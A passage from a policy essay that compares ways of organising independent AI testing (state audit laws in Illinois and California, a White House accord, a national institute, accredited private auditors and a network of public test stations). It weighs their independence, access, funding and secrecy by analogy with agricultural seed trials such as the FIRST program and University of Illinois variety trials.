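| Connecticut's pilot | No, companies volunteer | A mark of approval for products that meet the state's safety goals |
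| White House accord of September 2026 | Yes, for companies that keep to the accord | An outside assessment, by an assessor the accord doesn't define |

Under the Illinois law, the developer hires its own auditor. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the report must appear within 30 days, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements for a safety framework, which the developer writes. A developer could therefore pass by following a weak framework.

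California's two new laws, signed in September 2026, regulate AI auditors but do not require audits. From January 1, 2029, only auditors in the state's registry may carry out covered AI audits, which assess the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that they would add to a patchwork of rules.

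California may go further and require evaluators inside the most advanced developers. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should do so, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026).

Connecticut's pilot follows a model favored by the advocacy group Fathom, in which the state sets safety goals and independent experts verify that products meet them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls for "real evaluation, not a transparency audit". Such an evaluation would be closer to a seed trial than the Illinois audit is.

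The White House accord is less specific. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs an audit firm that would benefit from stricter qualifications, but is right that the accord leaves these points undefined.

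Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would let evaluators work without a license, according to The Next Web. It would also override some state laws, although Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. If the final version overrode the Illinois act, the country could lose its only audit requirement before any audit under it took place.

None of these measures would help an AI buyer much in choosing between products. Two developers can both comply with a law even if one's model makes twice as many medical errors as the other's. The Illinois audit resembles an inspection of a seed company's records. Such an inspection could uncover dangerous practices that no field trial would show, but a farmer couldn't use it to choose which variety to plant.

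### A private seed tester

A private organization can also run comparative trials. Farmers' Independent Research of Seed Technologies, or FIRST, began in Illinois in 1997 as an association of farmers and businesses. By 2022 it was testing corn and soybeans in 15 states with 11 field managers, according to Li.

The best argument for private testing is scale. A seed company that sells across the Corn Belt can reach farmers in many states through one organization, instead of entering a separate university trial in each. In 2018 FIRST, a private testing program, tested 686 soybean varieties from 54 companies nationally, while the University of Illinois tested 252 from 21 companies in its state trials. Even within Illinois, FIRST had 18 soybean sites in 2015 and the university had 13.

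FIRST's Illinois trials do not seem to explain the fall in entries to the university's trials. The number of companies and the number of varieties in the university's trials both peaked in 2002, six years before FIRST began to publish its trial data. FIRST's Illinois entries then stayed fairly steady, at 201 in 2015. Li suggests that companies may instead have moved their testing to FIRST at the national level, or lost interest as farmers turned to advisers and sales staff.

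The timing is uncertain, though. Li treats 2008 as the year FIRST entered the Illinois market, although it had existed in the state since 1997. If FIRST was already attracting seed companies before it published, comparing the years before and after 2008 would miss part of its effect.

Seed companies pay FIRST's fees, although it sounds like a tester that works for users. It publishes only the best yields, so a farmer can't learn which varieties to avoid. All the soybean varieties in its 2015 Illinois trials were genetically modified, while about 18 percent of those in the university's trials were conventional, so a farmer who grew conventional soybeans could get results only from the university.

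A tester funded by its users would avoid some of these problems. Hospitals could pool money to test medical models, much as soybean growers fund Iowa State's nematode trials through a levy. But every grower pays the levy. If a hospital group relied on voluntary payments, many hospitals would wait for others to pay and then ask a colleague for the results.

### The four designs side by side

The table assumes that the network has a coordinating office and that a clearinghouse assigns the private auditors. Without the clearinghouse, the auditors would be much less independent.

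| | Network of public stations | National institute | Accredited private auditors | Private tester like FIRST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independence** | Fairly strong, because several states employ the testers | Strong against developers but weak against the government that funds it | Moderate, because developers don't choose the auditor but still supply the money | Weak, because the companies it tests pay the fees |
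| **Access** | Good after release, but weak before it because universities can't compel developers | Good before release, because the government can put pressure on developers | Deep if a law requires it, otherwise only with consent | Limited to what companies enter |
| **Funding** | Vulnerable to recessions, but unlikely to disappear all at once | Potentially large, but Congress could cut it in one vote | Steady if audits are compulsory, because developers must pay | Unsteady, because income falls with entries |
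| **Coordination** | Difficult, because each station has its own employer | Easy, because one director assigns the work | Moderate, because the clearinghouse assigns audits but firms compete | Easy, because one organization runs every site |
| **Comparability** | Potentially the best, because stations can share tests and also try different harnesses | Consistent, but one laboratory's methods may favor some models | Weak, because each audit concerns one company's practices | Good for published entries, but the worst results are missing |
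| **Secrecy** | Weak if every site holds secrets, because a thief has more targets | Strong, because one site is easier to guard | Moderate, because contracts protect secrets but several firms hold them | Weak, because it exists to test products for sale |

The national institute does best on access and secrecy, which matter most for testing an unreleased model's hacking ability. The network's advantages matter more for a hospital or a school choosing among finished products. A national institute could make its results easier to compare by paying outside teams to test models with their own harnesses, but as it hired more teams it would start to become a network.

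### Plans that combine the designs

Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would have the federal government make the decisions and existing outside research centers do the testing. Liu argues that the extra cost would be manageable because the centers already have contracts and technical staff.

The plan for NAIL expresses less confidence in the existing centers. It says the Software Engineering Institute, one of Liu's candidates, focuses on defense and doesn't do the comprehensive evaluation of frontier models that the Commerce Department needs. Both proposals can be right, because Liu needs assessors only for the executive order's cybersecurity tests. Her centers might be able to judge whether a model can attack a power station but have little to offer a school that wants a reliable AI tutor.

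The TEST AI Act would give federal laboratories and universities a shared role. Senator Ben Ray Luján introduced it in May 2025, and seven months later it was still in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to congress.wiki (2025). Under the bill, NIST and the Energy Department, which sponsors many of the national laboratories, would agree within 180 days to work together and would build testbeds within two years. Testbeds are controlled settings for measuring an AI system's reliability, security, privacy and bias.

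Under the bill, a working group from government, universities and industry would advise on what to measure, and the resulting strategy would be public. This would help different stations use the same methods. But the bill is mainly about AI that federal agencies use, and it seems to let universities advise on methods without giving them stations of their own. Developers in the working group could also push for tests that their models already pass. NIST's program of hidden datasets has begun a small part of this work without the law.

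Public money could also support private auditors. In March 2024, the NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* favored more federal support for independent auditing, such as help for auditors in getting access to systems. The NTIA is a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications. Commenters had told it that there were too few qualified evaluators and that auditors could fall under the influence of the companies that hired them.

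A network could help with the second problem by checking the auditors' work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends independent, public analysis of audit quality, but suggests that AI companies, investors, insurers and philanthropists pay for it. A public station could do some of this analysis by repeating a sample of an auditor's tests once the model was on sale. If the results differed widely, the clearinghouse could investigate before assigning that auditor more work. The station would need the auditor's harness and settings, so accreditation would have to require auditors to share them.

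A university might serve as an auditor under the Illinois law, if it counted as a qualified and independent third party. The University of Illinois already tests private companies' soybeans for a fee. But a developer would have to hire the university, which could lose the contract after a critical report. If the developer also paid for research in the university's computer science department, the university would have to show that its testers had nothing to gain from a favorable audit.
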